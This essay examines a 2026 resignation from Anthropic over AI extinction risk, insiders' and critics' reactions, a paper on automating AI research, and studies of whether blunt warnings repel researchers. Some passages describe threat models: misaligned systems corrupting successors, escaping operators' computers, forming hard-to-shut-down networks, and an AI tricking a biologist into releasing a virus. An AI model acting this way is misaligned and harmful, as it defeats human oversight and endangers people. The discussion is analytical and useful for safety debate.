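Coxon was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. On X he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to withstand the pressure of competition, though he didn't call it fake. He said that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a rival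 to move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to carry on.

| | Pacing the Frontier | Coxon's posts |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 1,134 employees at launch | One departing employee |
| Danger | AI outruns people's ability to understand or control it | AI "could kill us all" by the end of the decade |
| Probability | No figure ("a real risk") | No figure ("could") |
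| Policy | Tools for slowing down later | Perhaps a temporary ban on improving models |
| The companies | Competition prevents any of them from slowing down alone | "Neither company is acting responsibly" |

The last row probably matters most for who could agree in public. Amodei signed the petition, but he could hardly have signed a text that called his own company irresponsible. The gap on policy was smaller than the tone suggests. According to NDTV, Coxon wrote that preventing a global race "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban", which is more cautious than anything in Yudkowsky's 2023 article.

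Coxon seems to think extinction is more likely than his posts revealed. In the posts, he reported only that other people believed it was possible. He later told the BBC that if progress does not slow, there is a high probability that everyone will die in the near future, according to Dnes.bg's *Работещите в сферата на ИИ са "искрено уплашени" за бъдещето на човечеството*, a Bulgarian report on the interview. This is close to an unhedged claim, but the translation may have strengthened it, as can easily happen with an English phrase such as "a good chance".

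Lichtenberg (2026) observes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that researchers had given such warnings for years. Coxon's posts reached a much larger audience, with more than 100 million views within days. This was partly because he had prepared by giving the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before posting, as Gizmodo reports, and partly because a senior colleague quickly agreed with him.

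### What Coxon's supporters put their names to

Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected nine AI experts, Coxon among them, under a headline saying that they were warning AI "could kill us all very soon". Their actual words vary a lot, as do those of other insiders who spoke up that week:

| Person | Position | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Leads alignment science at Anthropic | More than a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade |
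| Samuel Marks | Leads scalable oversight at Anthropic | Developers believe AI could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly within a few years |
| Alex Turner | Left Google DeepMind in June | Many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone |
| Anna Wang | Technical staff at Anthropic | Coxon's view is common among her peers |
| Jason Wolfe | Technical staff at OpenAI | Doesn't know his probability of "literal extinction", but thinks humanity will need luck |
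| Andreas Kirsch | Google DeepMind | Worried that AI will kill everyone, through near-term or long-term risks |
| Julie Steele | Safety researcher at OpenAI | The companies need to slow down |
| Paul Christiano | Joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit | A meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control, in which most people could die |

Hubinger is the only person in the table who gave a probability of extinction. Turner and Marks described what developers in general believe, and Steele supported a policy. Wolfe declined to estimate the probability of extinction and said only that AI could go badly for humanity in several ways, but he appears on a list whose headline overstates this as a warning that AI could kill us all.

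Soares thinks extinction is the most likely outcome, but none of them wrote that. Hubinger's "more than 10%" sets no upper limit, but someone who thought the figure was 60% probably wouldn't put it that way.

When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that 10% was not unreasonable, he was responding to Hubinger's estimate, according to Ball in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. His support is therefore weaker evidence than if he had arrived at 10% independently. But Hinton had been warning about extinction long before this, so he was not simply following Hubinger.

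Staff also discussed the posts among themselves. The New York Times saw messages from an internal Anthropic chat and described them in an article that also ran in The Straits Times as *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*. "It's what we've all been saying," one employee wrote. Another wrote that Coxon "took the group chat public" and called this a good thing. A dozen employees told The New York Times about similar conversations at OpenAI, Meta and Google.

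If Anthropic staff had all been sharing their fears with one another, they knew that their colleagues felt the same way and were keeping quiet in front of outsiders, so this was not pluralistic ignorance. Connor Leahy, who works for ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI regulation, said people kept quiet because they were afraid of seeming "too alarmist, too extreme". So Coxon may have changed what company researchers were willing to say without changing what many of them believed. Academics rarely have such a group chat, so they could still be mistaken about what their colleagues think.

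More cautious insiders had also spoken up that week. Hours before Coxon posted, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and added "I'm honestly not sure", as quoted in Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). Pachocki went further in his essay *An Alien Mind*, writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Pachocki is far more senior than Coxon and was criticising a race in which his own company was a leader. But Coxon's posts were the ones that reached the singer Sheryl Crow, who urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously.

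### The insiders who laughed

Other people who had worked at AI companies thought the warnings were silly. The BBC spoke to several from OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind, and some answered with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa", according to Mesazhi, an Albanian news site that summarised the report. One, who had known Coxon at OpenAI, found the renewed fear exaggerated because it came with so little detail or evidence.

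Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, objected that there is no real evidence that AI models will inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths. This is a good objection to Yudkowsky and Soares, who are nearly certain of that outcome, but a weaker one to Hubinger, who can accept that it is not inevitable and still give it a probability of more than 10%.

Rishub Jain, who worked at DeepMind for seven years before founding a company that does AI safety research, said people in the industry were laughing at the news coverage partly because the idea is so old. Nobody at an AI company, he explained, had suddenly realised the week before that AI might kill everyone. That is nearly the same observation as the Anthropic employee's "It's what we've all been saying". It doesn't make Jain a sceptic, since someone can find the coverage funny without thinking the risk is negligible.

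Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end* reports that Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, whose dismissal of the scenarios as "sci-fi" was among the bluntest, belongs to OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council. So, like Coxon, he was criticising an organisation he knew from the inside, but he drew the opposite conclusion about extinction.

Gary Marcus rejected part of the warning and welcomed the rest. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that he told Business Insider he knew of no realistic scenario for killing all humans. He also thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon. But Talking Points Memo quotes him calling Coxon's account of dangerous thinking at the two companies "disconcerting (and plausible)". Marcus has long criticised those companies, so he had reason to prefer the accusation of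 irresponsibility to the prediction.

The same people often worried about other dangers. The BBC's interviewees mentioned users who get around a model's safety restrictions and the growing military use of AI. More than 100 people in the field had also signed a letter asking for outside evaluators who are meaningfully independent of the companies, a request that a researcher could support while dismissing Coxon's posts.

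### The missing mechanism

The most common complaint was that Coxon never explained how AI would kill everyone. He partly agreed, writing that he needed to work on this but that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios".

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon had published no emails or screenshots, identified no project that anyone could shut down, and proposed no legislation. Her complaint is fair when applied to his accusation that "Neither company is acting responsibly", because that is a claim about the present, and evidence for it ought to exist if it is true. But Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors and that he feared what the race would lead it to do, so he may have had no incriminating documents to publish. Such documents also would not have shown how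 a future AI could kill everyone, which is what the scientists wanted to know.

Eric Xing and Heidy Khlaaf made a scientific case against the warnings in interviews with CNN that Scripps News carried. Besides comparing a virus to Lego without instructions, Xing pointed out that anybody can find blueprints for chemical weapons online, yet such weapons are rare because laws and police control the materials. Khlaaf made a similar point about nuclear weapons, whose control systems have no connection to the public internet. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, had to enter on a USB drive.

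Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts about AI, answered that an AI could get help from people. Biologists already ask chatbots which experiments to run, and he found it easy to imagine a much cleverer system tricking one of them into building and releasing a virus. Stuxnet fits his answer as well as Khlaaf's, since a gap between networks keeps software out only as long as nobody carries it across. Police and export controls are harder to get around this way, because a tricked biologist would still have to order the materials.

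Soares didn't think an AI would need to trick a person into helping it. He suggested it might make new life forms in an automated laboratory, or gain control of robots that can build power plants and more robots. But he considered such details beside the point, because he thought a self-improving AI would find methods that people can't imagine.

This argument has some merit. A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can be sure of losing without being able to predict a single move, and it would be foolish to insist on knowing the moves before believing this. But that confidence comes from a long record of grandmasters beating beginners, and nobody has a record of superintelligent machines. Chess also has fixed rules that both players know. Xing objects that biology doesn't work like that. If nobody knows in advance whether a molecule will hold together, even a very clever designer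 has to make it and test it, and experiments take time and leave traces. This makes a sudden, secret attack less likely, though it doesn't rule one out.

Killing literally everyone is also much harder than causing the worst disaster in history. With a world population of 8.3 billion, a virus that killed 99.9% of people would leave

8,300,000,000 × 0.001 = 8,300,000

survivors, roughly the population of Switzerland or a little less. To finish the job, an AI would have to hunt down the survivors or make the planet uninhabitable. This is why Soares talks about machines that "transform the world into a configuration that we cannot survive", and why his argument depends on superintelligence much more than on any virus. Christiano's statement that most people could die is easier to defend because it doesn't need this last step. The mechanism objection is therefore at its strongest against literal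 extinction, and considerably weaker against catastrophe.

Khlaaf wanted claims that could be proved or disproved, as Barnett and colleagues had wanted from the book. How much detail to require depends partly on what action the claim is used to support. Xing's demand for physical evidence before anybody legislates is a reasonable standard for a worldwide ban. It seems too demanding for the petition's request, because preparing the means to slow down takes few resources and would be useful in many scenarios, including some in which nobody dies.

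### Whether extinction talk is marketing

Coxon wrote that the fear of extinction "is not a marketing stunt", presumably because he knew that many readers would think it was. Ghaffary, in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, lists common suspicions about such warnings. They might advertise how powerful a company's product is, present its leaders as the safest people to build it, or encourage regulation that suits the company. Guerrero-Saade added that such talk helps the companies recruit certain people. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, and had a lot to gain if investors thought the companies were building the most important technology in history.

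Coxon's conduct is hard to explain as salesmanship. Anthropic employees must stay six months before any of their shares vest, and he left after four, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had just accused the company of gambling with people's lives, which was unlikely to raise their price. He did gain fame, which some people value more than money, but he could have gained most of it by resigning two months later, after some of his Anthropic shares had vested.

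The other insiders gave up less. Turner had already left DeepMind. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of surviving, and that he and his colleagues were simply scared. He may well have meant it, but he still had the equity. Hubinger and Marks also remained at Anthropic. Public alarm could raise or lower the value of their shares, so it is unclear whether they stood to gain or lose financially from speaking out.

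The consequences for the companies were mostly bad. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the laboratories as "in full panic" over public opinion even before the resignation. Their worst fear was that both political parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the November elections. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, then said that Anthropic's share sale must wait until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause AI development. A company that wanted to impress investors is unlikely to have planned this. Earlier warnings may still have been meant as publicity, because companies can misjudge the effect of their own publicity.

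If talk of extinction sold AI well, we would expect other companies to use it too, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang complains that it scares investors away. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* is more suspicious of the companies' requests for regulation, and points out that Altman and Musk had recently attended a meeting at which the US government promoted light regulation to other countries. An executive who asks for strict rules and soon afterwards helps to promote loose ones deserves some suspicion. This is evidence that the requests for rules may be insincere, but the executives could still fear extinction.

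The charge of self-interest fits the petition better than it fits Coxon's posts. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. If it agrees with them to slow down together, it may break antitrust law, which The New York Times reported was a worry for the companies. A slowdown organised by the government would solve both problems, and Anthropic and OpenAI gave up nothing through the petition in the meantime. The signatories may still be sincere, because someone terrified of a race would ask for the same thing.

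Ball, a science writer, makes a subtler version of the charge. He thinks the industry has spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men who create things beyond ordinary comprehension, and that its members now seem to believe it. On this view, Coxon and Hubinger are sincere but mistaken. Coxon's lost shares don't refute this, since people often make sacrifices for false beliefs.

Ball's theory doesn't show that the belief is false, either. It is mainly useful for countering the idea that the warning should be accepted because of who is giving it. Ball complains that journalists assumed the people making the technology must know best, and he quotes the linguist Emily Bender's criticism of "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". People who train language models have good evidence about how quickly the models are improving, but much less about whether someone could assemble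 a new virus unnoticed. Xing has better credentials on that subject than Coxon.

Sincere warnings can also make matters worse for the companies. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, was more shocked by Hubinger's reply than by the resignation, and he treats the reply as a threat in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. If Hubinger had been exaggerating, his employer would be guilty of tasteless publicity, but if he believed what he wrote, he was helping a company build something he thought had more than a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. Hubinger's defence is that Anthropic is trying its best and that the danger would be no smaller without it. Coxon had given up on the same reasoning.

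### Why the quotations don't measure opinion

It would be easy to count the names on each side and conclude that most company researchers agree with Coxon. Such a count could be badly wrong. Suppose the leading companies employ 5,000 researchers, of whom 1,000 agree with him and 4,000 don't. Those who agree are frightened and want others to know, so one in 50 posts something. Those who disagree mostly shrug, and only one in 400 bothers. The public then sees

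1,000 / 50 = 20 posts in support and 4,000 / 400 = 10 against.

Support looks twice as common as disagreement, but disagreement is four times as common as support. The error would go the other way if supporters feared for their jobs and critics didn't. The posts would then make Coxon look more isolated than he was.

Journalists also choose which people to include. Zeteo looked for experts who had raised the alarm and found nine, while the BBC looked for people who hadn't and found several. There are thousands of researchers to choose from, so a reporter could fill either list whether 10% or 90% of them agreed with Coxon.

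The petition has many more names, but as with the 2023 statement, nobody reported how many employees saw it and declined to sign. It also provides little evidence about views on extinction, as Song's and Gao's comments show. Wang's "common sentiment amongst my peers" is an impression from the people she happens to talk to.

Marks wrote that the more senior employees are, the more concerned they tend to be. An anonymous survey of everyone who does technical work at the leading companies could test this, if the companies allowed it and most people answered. It could also include separate questions about extinction, loss of control, and what would happen if somebody built superintelligence. Neither the AI Impacts surveys nor the Cybernews poll can substitute for such a survey.

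So far, the quotations show only that one person who leads safety research at Anthropic puts the risk of extinction above 10%, and that some people who have worked at OpenAI, Meta or DeepMind find such warnings laughable. A journalist who attributes either view to "insiders" leaves out those who disagree.

### A cautious sequel in September

Later in September, more than twenty researchers published a long paper on the process that Coxon and the petitioners feared. The researchers included Hinton, Bengio, Andrew Barto, Pachocki, Dawn Song, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer than Coxon's posts to the chain of reasoning that critics had asked for, but the last part of the chain, which they most wanted, is incomplete.

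Chan and colleagues treat AI systems that improve at research as a growing workforce, and think recursive self-improvement has begun in a weak form. Anthropic reports that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. But Chan and colleagues judge that the gains are not yet large enough to start an intelligence explosion.

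Whether the process speeds up or fizzles out depends on a quantity they call r, the returns to research effort. New ideas get harder to find as a field advances, so each improvement takes more work than the last. If r is below 1, this difficulty grows faster than the workforce, and progress slows. If r is above 1, the workforce grows faster and progress accelerates. Suppose the automated workforce first doubles in ten months, and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before. The second takes eight months, the third 6.4, and the tenth

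10 × 0.8⁹ ≈ 1.3 months.

After ten doublings, or a little under four years, the workforce is about a thousand times larger. If each doubling took 20% more time than the one before, the tenth alone would take more than four years.

Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If AI did all the research, if r stayed that high, and if nothing else slowed the work, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

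Those are big conditions, as the paper acknowledges, and the estimates rest on limited data. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Nobody knows whether experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but if they must, software improvements alone could not produce an explosion. Training a leading model can also take three months or more, and a bigger workforce may not be able to shorten that time by much.

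They mention extinction only once, and cautiously, writing that a loss of control "could potentially lead to" various catastrophes, including "at the extreme, the marginalization or extinction of humanity". They describe how misaligned systems might corrupt their successors, escape their operators' computers and form networks that people can't easily shut down, but refer readers to other work for how this could kill everyone. They partly answer Xing's confidence in existing safeguards by arguing that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture and inject each dose of vaccine.

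The phrase "could potentially" reveals little about what Hinton and his co-authors each believe. Hinton thinks a 10% chance of extinction within a decade is reasonable, but his co-authors could have accepted the same wording if they thought the chance was 1% or 40%. People with such different estimates could also agree on the paper's demands, which are that governments find out how far the companies have automated their research, develop ways to constrain an explosion, and prepare society for the effects. These demands go further than the petition's but don't include a halt.

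An October paper deals with the bottleneck that probably matters most. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much work it gets out of each unit of computing power. Improving only the second eventually stops helping, because the remaining human tasks hold everything up. If people must still do the tasks that take 10% of a project's time, and nobody can skip them, then even infinitely fast AI on the other 90% makes the project at most

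1 / 0.10 = 10

times faster. To go beyond that, AI has to take over some of the remaining 10%.

According to the same paper, researchers have no agreed measure of how automated AI research is. The companies own most of the relevant data and publish parts of it when they choose. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to consider requiring companies to report to officials and independent auditors, who could then check how close self-improvement is instead of relying on resignation posts and company blogs.

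## Whether unhedged claims cost safety advocates allies among researchers

The cautious September paper on automated AI research has more than twenty authors, while the academics who endorse *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on its website include only two computer science professors. This difference doesn't show that blunt claims drive researchers away, because a researcher who thinks a claim is false will refuse to endorse it however politely someone phrases it. Safety advocates lose an ally by being blunt only if the same person would have helped after hearing a hedged version.

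Researchers count as allies here only if they act, for example by signing a statement, collaborating on safety research or choosing a safety problem to work on. Most of the available studies measured beliefs or preferences instead, so they offer only indirect evidence on whether unhedged claims drive allies away.

### How blunt claims could lose or win allies

A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance might be glad to work on making AI systems easier to monitor. But if she hears that everyone will die, and assumes all safety advocates believe this, she may decide that she doesn't belong among them. A professor who has read one article by Yudkowsky may assume that the whole field agrees with him, which could hurt the reputation of more moderate advocates. A confident forecast that fails could also make researchers distrust the next warning.

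Bluntness might also help. An extreme group can raise or lower support for the moderate groups in its movement, which sociologists call a *radical flank effect*. Blunt claims could raise that support if a demand to shut down data centres makes a request for safety testing look modest. They could also make people more willing to say in public what they already believe.

| Mechanism | What we should see if it is at work |
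|---|---|
| Repulsion | Partly worried researchers help less after an unhedged version than after a hedged one |
| Taint by association | Moderate groups lose support when researchers hear unhedged claims from others |
| Lost credibility | Researchers distrust later warnings after a confident forecast fails |
| Radical flank effect | Moderate groups gain support, even if the blunt speakers lose it |
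| Permission | More researchers speak in public, though private beliefs hardly change |

Several of these could happen at once, to different people. Whether a blunt group helps or hurts a more moderate one probably depends on whether listeners tell the two apart. The word "doomer" makes that harder, since people use it for both Amodei and Soares.

How much a failed forecast costs depends heavily on how confident it was. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that a forecaster is reliable or is an alarmist whose predicted disasters happen only 5% of the time. The forecaster gives a disaster a 98% chance by a certain date, and it doesn't happen. The probability that he is reliable falls from 50% to

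0.02 / (0.02 + 0.95) ≈ 2%.

If he had said 10%, it would have fallen only to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.95), or about 49%.

Yudkowsky and Soares have partly protected themselves by giving no date, and their claim can't be proven wrong until somebody builds a superintelligence. But critics may blame them for other people's failed forecasts. David Sacks, for example, dismissed "the Doomer narratives" in general because one prediction had failed.

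### What researchers thought of the arguments

In February and March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the dangers of advanced AI. Gates chose 92 from people who had submitted papers to the NeurIPS or ICML conferences. Gates asked them about the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The researchers were split on whether the argument was valid.

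Raising the subject did not drive these researchers away. When Gates contacted them again five or six months later, 95% responded. About half said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. However, the questions did not include the claim that everyone would die, and Gates spent the time listening to objections. The interviews therefore show that researchers will discuss the danger with a patient stranger, but reveal little about how they respond to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

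Far fewer researchers were interested in joining the work. Of the 55 who answered the question, 13 were potentially interested in alignment research, and that share probably overstates interest because Gates was less likely to ask people who had rejected the arguments. Almost all of the 13 said they would need to learn more, or to have a specific research question or some incentive. Others said that it wasn't their problem, or that they wanted to see examples of the danger in current systems, and a softer tone would not have provided those examples or anything the 13 said they needed.

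Later that year, Gates and Collin Burns tested which introductions to AI safety appealed to machine learning researchers. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), about 28 randomly chosen conference authors read or watched eight pieces and rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, agreed with it and learned from it. They preferred a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher. They least liked pieces by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, analysts at Open Philanthropy whose arguments for catastrophic risk were popular among effective altruists. In written comments, researchers complained about philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and asked for empirical evidence.

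This is weaker evidence that the subject repels researchers than it first appears, because the runner-up was a talk by Gates that is almost entirely about alignment and existential risk. The talk discussed what other researchers had said in the interviews and addressed their objections. Some participants may have been polite about it because Gates was running the test and hadn't paid them yet, though Gates found them happy to criticise. Still, the ranking suggests that researchers will tolerate the subject when it is approached through their colleagues' views.

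The test has other problems. Everybody read the pieces in the same order, and Carlsmith's and Cotra's may have suffered from coming straight after Steinhardt's. The pieces also carried their authors' names, so a researcher might call an argument "speculative" if it came from an unknown analyst but "thought-provoking" if it came from a respected colleague. Finally, Gates and Burns compared only hedged texts. None was as blunt as MIRI's book, and even the two least popular had cautious titles, "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" and "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI".

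Researchers may also like a text without becoming allies. Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment, and one commenter under *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* guessed that a typical researcher would read them and continue his career as before. Another reader thought such posts might start people thinking about related problems and make them more receptive a year later. Gates and Burns did not ask whether anyone had changed his mind, so their results support neither guess.

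Severin Field's experiment in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* comes closer to testing the effect of wording, because he assigned the readings at random. One group read a summary of alignment fears by Stuart Russell, and another read a vivid, emotional scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. A third read a piece by the programmer Bill Joy on the dangers of other technologies, and the control group read a Wired article about blocking malicious uses of AI. Readers rated Russell's piece the most plausible and convincing.

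Field did not find that reading Aschenbrenner left people less concerned than before. This counts against the idea that alarming material strongly repels researchers, though his groups were too small to reveal a modest backlash. Some readers were irritated, and one dismissed Aschenbrenner's text as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

### The audience at Harvard

The Harvard study is newer and did measure changes of mind, but hardly any of its subjects were AI researchers. In March 2026 Soares gave a talk of about 13 minutes based on the book. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. Kestin and Soares wrote the study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, together, so Soares helped evaluate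 his own talk.

About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both before and after. Their mean estimate of extinction or permanent disempowerment, on the assumption that AI development continues largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, which sounds more dramatic than it was, since 61% of people didn't change their answers at all. The changes depended a lot on how much people had already heard about the arguments:

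| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

A critic of MIRI could cite the last row as proof that bluntness fails with experts, but the 20% is two people. Suppose these ten had the same 22% chance of raising their estimates as the group above them. The probability that none of them would do so is

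0.78¹⁰ ≈ 0.08,

which is unlikely but far from impossible. "Expert level" also described how much people had heard about the risk, and someone could choose it without ever having trained a model. Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers in any subject.

The 40 people who answered only the first survey are a bigger problem. Some presumably forgot or had to leave. But anyone who disliked the talk enough to walk out would also be among them, so the study could have lost the people Soares repelled. Those who stayed may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, although they answered anonymously.

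A sample like this can show that a blunt case doesn't put off most people who choose to hear it, and that it may persuade newcomers. Kestin and Soares had no comparison audience that heard a hedged talk, so nobody knows whether hedging would have persuaded more people or fewer. A machine learning researcher who would never attend such an event might react quite differently.

### The case that extinction talk excludes researchers

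Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue in *AI Safety for Everyone* that tying AI safety to existential risk may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons. They also expect this to make people who reject predictions of catastrophe resist safety measures.

For example, an engineer might work on keeping classifiers reliable when their input is noisy. Her methods might one day help to control a much more powerful system, and she would like companies to test their products more thoroughly, but she thinks extinction is very unlikely. If attending a safety workshop seems to mean agreeing that everyone will die, she will probably present her work somewhere else. Safety advocates then lose her skills and her support for testing rules that she would have backed for her own reasons. If Yudkowsky and Soares were right about extinction, this loss would be even worse, because such engineers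 would be needed more urgently.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh support part of this argument with a literature review. They searched two databases in November 2023, followed the references of 11 influential papers, and ended up with 383 papers on AI safety. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour by AI systems, and only some of those papers were about existential risk.

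Their search made this result more likely. It included papers with "robust" in the title, abstract or keywords, as well as "safe" or "align", so it was bound to find a lot of work on noisy data. It also left out most preprints and all the online forums where people discuss extinction most. Even so, the review is strong evidence that many engineers do useful safety work without any interest in extinction.

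Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review doesn't show that anyone was excluded. The number of papers kept growing after 2016, so talk of extinction did not stop engineers from doing the work. Some may have avoided the word "safety" or turned down a collaboration, but the review could not detect this. It describes a "divisive and sometimes unhealthy atmosphere" without measuring how many people this has put off. Kasirzadeh states more firmly in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, published by Tech Policy Press, that a narrow focus "sidelines" people already fixing today's brittle systems, but cites the same review.

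The argument also applies to hedged claims. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh cite the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which is hedged, among the texts that tie AI safety to existential risk. If they are right, adding "might" to a sentence about everyone dying will not win back the engineer. Advocates would have to talk about other dangers too, or stop defining the field by extinction. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) contains a similar complaint, that some researchers and organisations restrict the field largely or entirely to catastrophes from future systems.

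*Whose Safety?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that this restriction extends to published research. Of 2,182 AI safety papers, only 28, or 1.3%, addressed catastrophic risk. The study mainly criticizes the papers for never naming Black communities, but it also describes safety research as overtaking ethics research at mainstream venues. We would not expect a field to grow like that if its association with extinction were driving away large numbers of researchers, although the money and attention drawn by language models could hide a considerable loss. The 1.3% is also weak evidence of why people do the work, because an author who is terrified of extinction can write an abstract that mentions only jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions.

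Co-authorship data is a limited way to find missing allies. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps co-authorship among safety and ethics researchers. To make the network dense enough to analyse, it leaves out everyone with only one paper, about 78% of the authors. A researcher who tried one safety project, disliked the people involved and never returned would therefore be missing. Even a wide gap between the two groups could have causes other than unhedged claims, since they often work in different departments and use different methods.

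### An ally who objected to being called evil

Harsh language has put off at least one researcher who shared the fear. In an online discussion of an essay by Soares, a commenter urged people to denounce the staff of AI companies as evil and ostracise them until they quit. The thread soon turned to Adolf Eichmann. An alignment researcher at OpenAI replied that he took the risk very seriously and had preordered MIRI's book, but that the thread did not make him want to deal with people who held such positions. He also told Soares he was disappointed that moderators had allowed it.

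This looks like both repulsion and taint, since Soares had written none of the offending comments. The moral condemnation offended the researcher, rather than the prediction of extinction, since he had chosen to buy a book whose title says that everyone will die. Someone can state a very high probability of extinction without calling anybody evil, and critics who complain about "alarmism" often don't separate the two. They may be hard to keep separate, though. If a company is likely to kill everyone, it is natural to ask whether the people who work there are to blame, and the commenter thought that warnings without blame would sound insincere.

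Violence could damage moderates' reputations much more severely. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* discusses an attack on a technology executive's home. A young man linked to the attack had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public Discord server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns against AI development. Nobody seems to have measured whether researchers became warier of safety groups afterwards.

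### Soares's case for courage

Soares thinks advocates worry far too much about repelling people. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argues that listeners pick up on a speaker's embarrassment about believing in extinction risk and treat the belief as shameful too, but are more likely to take the threat seriously when the speaker presents it as obvious and serious. He uses "cowardice" to mean diluting the content of the message, and he accepts that arrogance and overconfidence can annoy people and cause a backlash.

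Soares's evidence comes mostly from outside AI research. At a dinner, he encouraged the guests to speak frankly to an elected official, and the boldest thing anyone said was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years. Soares also asked roughly seven national security professionals to read the book. Five praised it strongly, one gave qualified praise and one said he had no time. Others who responded well included Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, the geneticist George Church and the actor Stephen Fry.

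By contrast, Soares reports that "most people who work in AI declined to comment." He doesn't say how many or why, though some may have feared their employers and others may have been busy. Most elected officials declined too, and some of those praised the book in private, so silence doesn't prove hostility. But the essay gives no example of bluntness winning over an AI researcher. The main successes it describes are with politicians, security professionals and public figures.

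MIRI is mainly trying to reach policymakers and the public, so it could accept losing some researchers' support if it won over enough senators. This is risky, because a senator who hears that AI will kill everyone is likely to ask a computer scientist whether it's true.

The essay's advice may also work less well on researchers. Politicians who can't check the argument have to rely partly on how confident the speaker seems. Researchers can examine the argument themselves, and a speaker who treats it as obvious may annoy them if they have just found a gap in it. Soares suggests asking dismissive people what they think they know that the Nobel laureates, laboratory heads and most cited researchers don't. But most of those people have said publicly only that there is a serious risk. Hinton's 10% is a good answer to someone who thinks the danger is zero, but not to someone who doubts that extinction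 is the expected result.

Soares advised the drafters of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file safety reports, to be much more explicit about extinction. After the governor vetoed the bill, a friend of his who had helped write it concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that it had been too timid, because critics such as Ted Cruz and J. D. Vance talked about regulation as if AI were an ordinary industry. He admits that the veto is consistent with both views. The book's endorsements later surprised the friend, who pointed out that even if bluntness succeeded in 2025, it might not have worked in 2023.

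### Radical flanks and permission to speak

Experiments on other movements offer some support for the radical flank effect. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants supported a moderate group more when the movement also had a radical one. The moderate group seemed less extreme by comparison, although it was described the same way in both cases.

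However, radical tactics, such as destroying property, produced this effect, while a radical agenda did not. An unhedged claim about extinction is not exactly a tactic or an agenda, but it is much closer to an agenda, and MIRI's demand for a worldwide halt is clearly an agenda. These results suggest that the book did little to make moderate safety groups look better.

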